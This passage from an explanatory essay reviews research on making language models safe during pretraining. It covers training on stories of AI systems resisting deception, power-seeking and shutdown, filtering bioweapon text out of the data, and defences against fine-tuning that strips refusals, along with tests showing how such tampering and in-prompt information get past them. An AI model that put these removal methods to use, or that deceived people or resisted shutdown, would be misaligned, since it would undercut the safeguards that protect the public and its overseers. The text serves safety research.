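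Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn about language and the world before safety lessons can connect with what it knows, but they haven't tested this. The comparison with children fits whether or not they are right, because parents teach toddlers not to hit people but wait years before explaining massacres.

Starting earlier made it easier to tell safe text from harmful text using the model's internal states, especially with the warning tags. But a clearer internal distinction doesn't necessarily mean a stronger restraint, because models can recognise harm and still help with it, as the fine-tuned models in Zhao and colleagues' study did.

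### Stories about well-behaved machines

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different disposition, an AI system's tendency to deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. About 1 percent of one model's training text consisted of synthetic stories, articles and reports in which AI systems face such temptations and behave well. In another model's text, the same share described AI systems behaving badly.

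The models then answered thousands of questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. The model trained with good examples did so 9 percent of the time, and the one trained with bad examples did so 51 percent of the time. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent on a set of questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching stories.

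Much of this difference remained after both models received the same assistant training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9 percent of the time. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and these models are far less capable than the leading ones.

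The bad examples had no such lasting effect. After assistant training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. If early training were hard to overwrite just because it came early, that model should have remained the worst.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples only in the last billion tokens of base training, so that the model saw about a tenth as many. After assistant training, this model chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had seen the examples throughout. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so the two-point difference may be due to chance. In any case, most of the benefit didn't depend on starting early.

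They then fine-tuned the assistants on nearly 1.9 million harmless conversations, mostly quiz questions and programming. The model with good examples behaved about as well as before, with no sign of the drift back towards pretraining that Ji and colleagues had described. But the other models also changed little, so this test gives no evidence that the good examples added resistance.

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all of them developed emergent misalignment. The good examples did not consistently protect against it.

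### Lacking the weapon

A model can also be safe because it lacks the knowledge to do harm. Such a model resembles an unarmed man, who may be willing to shoot, more than an armed man who is unwilling to.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such a model by removing text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. A program compared each document with a list of suspicious terms and set aside those that contained at least two. The researchers discarded all of these documents, over 8 percent of the total, in the stricter version, while in the milder one a small language model reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

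They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text and tested them on biology that is related to weapons but harmless. On four-option questions chosen to be hard to guess, where random guessing would score 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored about 44 percent and the mildly filtered one about 34 percent. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed scores on unrelated subjects.

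Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, in 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The filtered models withstood this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning can usually undo such suppression within a few hundred steps.

Refusals are probably so much easier to remove by fine-tuning than gaps in knowledge because the model has less to learn. A model that refuses to write a cruel rhyme can already write one, but a model that wasn't trained on a fact can't learn it from examples of compliance. Someone has to supply the fact, along with enough of the surrounding subject to make it useful.

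O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined person could run it for longer. They think the main obstacle would be collecting good training material, since the harmless research dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

But the protection largely disappears when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each. An additional defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text stopped the models from benefiting from the passages, but no defence held when the researchers combined the passages with fine-tuning.

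The filtered models had never had assistant training, so they had no refusals to remove. To test whether filtering also protects a tendency to refuse, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of Maini's assistants on harmful examples, one trained on ordinary pages and the other on pages filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered one was only slightly more resistant, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers misled it more easily. They conclude that filtering may work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as willingness to comply. They didn't test the version that had also learned from refusals and moral essays, which would have been the fairest test of whether values instilled early are harder to remove.

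The success with biology doesn't depend on early learning either. The filtered models lacked the information because it was missing from all of their training data. If it had appeared in the last few weeks of training, they would presumably have learned it then.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have also tried to protect a finished model's refusals from later fine-tuning by others. In one approach, they simulate such fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that the simulated attempts fail. In another, they scramble the internal states that lead to harmful answers.

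These defences have done badly in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with public weights, including five versions of a Llama 3 assistant that other researchers had hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings of each. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and accepted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a general exam. For every model, at least one attempt produced a rating above 0.74.

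Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences hold for several hundred. This may be partly because developers test against fewer kinds of attack, whereas someone who has the weights can keep trying until one works. A defence with an independent 90 percent chance of withstanding each of nine attacks would withstand all nine only 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹).

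The result is a worst case, and a hardened model might still withstand someone who tries once and gives up. It is also weak evidence about values instilled early, because the hardened versions were all made from a fully trained assistant.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tampering tests, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only one whose developer is known to have reported trying harmful fine-tuning before release.

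### Early lessons or more lessons?

There is no good evidence yet that a restraint learned earlier is harder to override, in soldiers or in models. Nearly all soldiers learned not to kill as children, so researchers have no group of late learners to compare them with. In models, extra lessons during pretraining helped refusals survive harmless fine-tuning, but starting those lessons earlier didn't reliably help more. Good examples in pretraining gave no consistent protection against harmful fine-tuning.

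A direct test would give two models the same safety lessons in the same quantity, one near the start of pretraining and the other at the end. Researchers would then give both identical assistant training and count how many harmful examples it took to stop each from refusing. At the size Tice and colleagues used, training a model from scratch cost about $35,000, so the pair would cost about $70,000.
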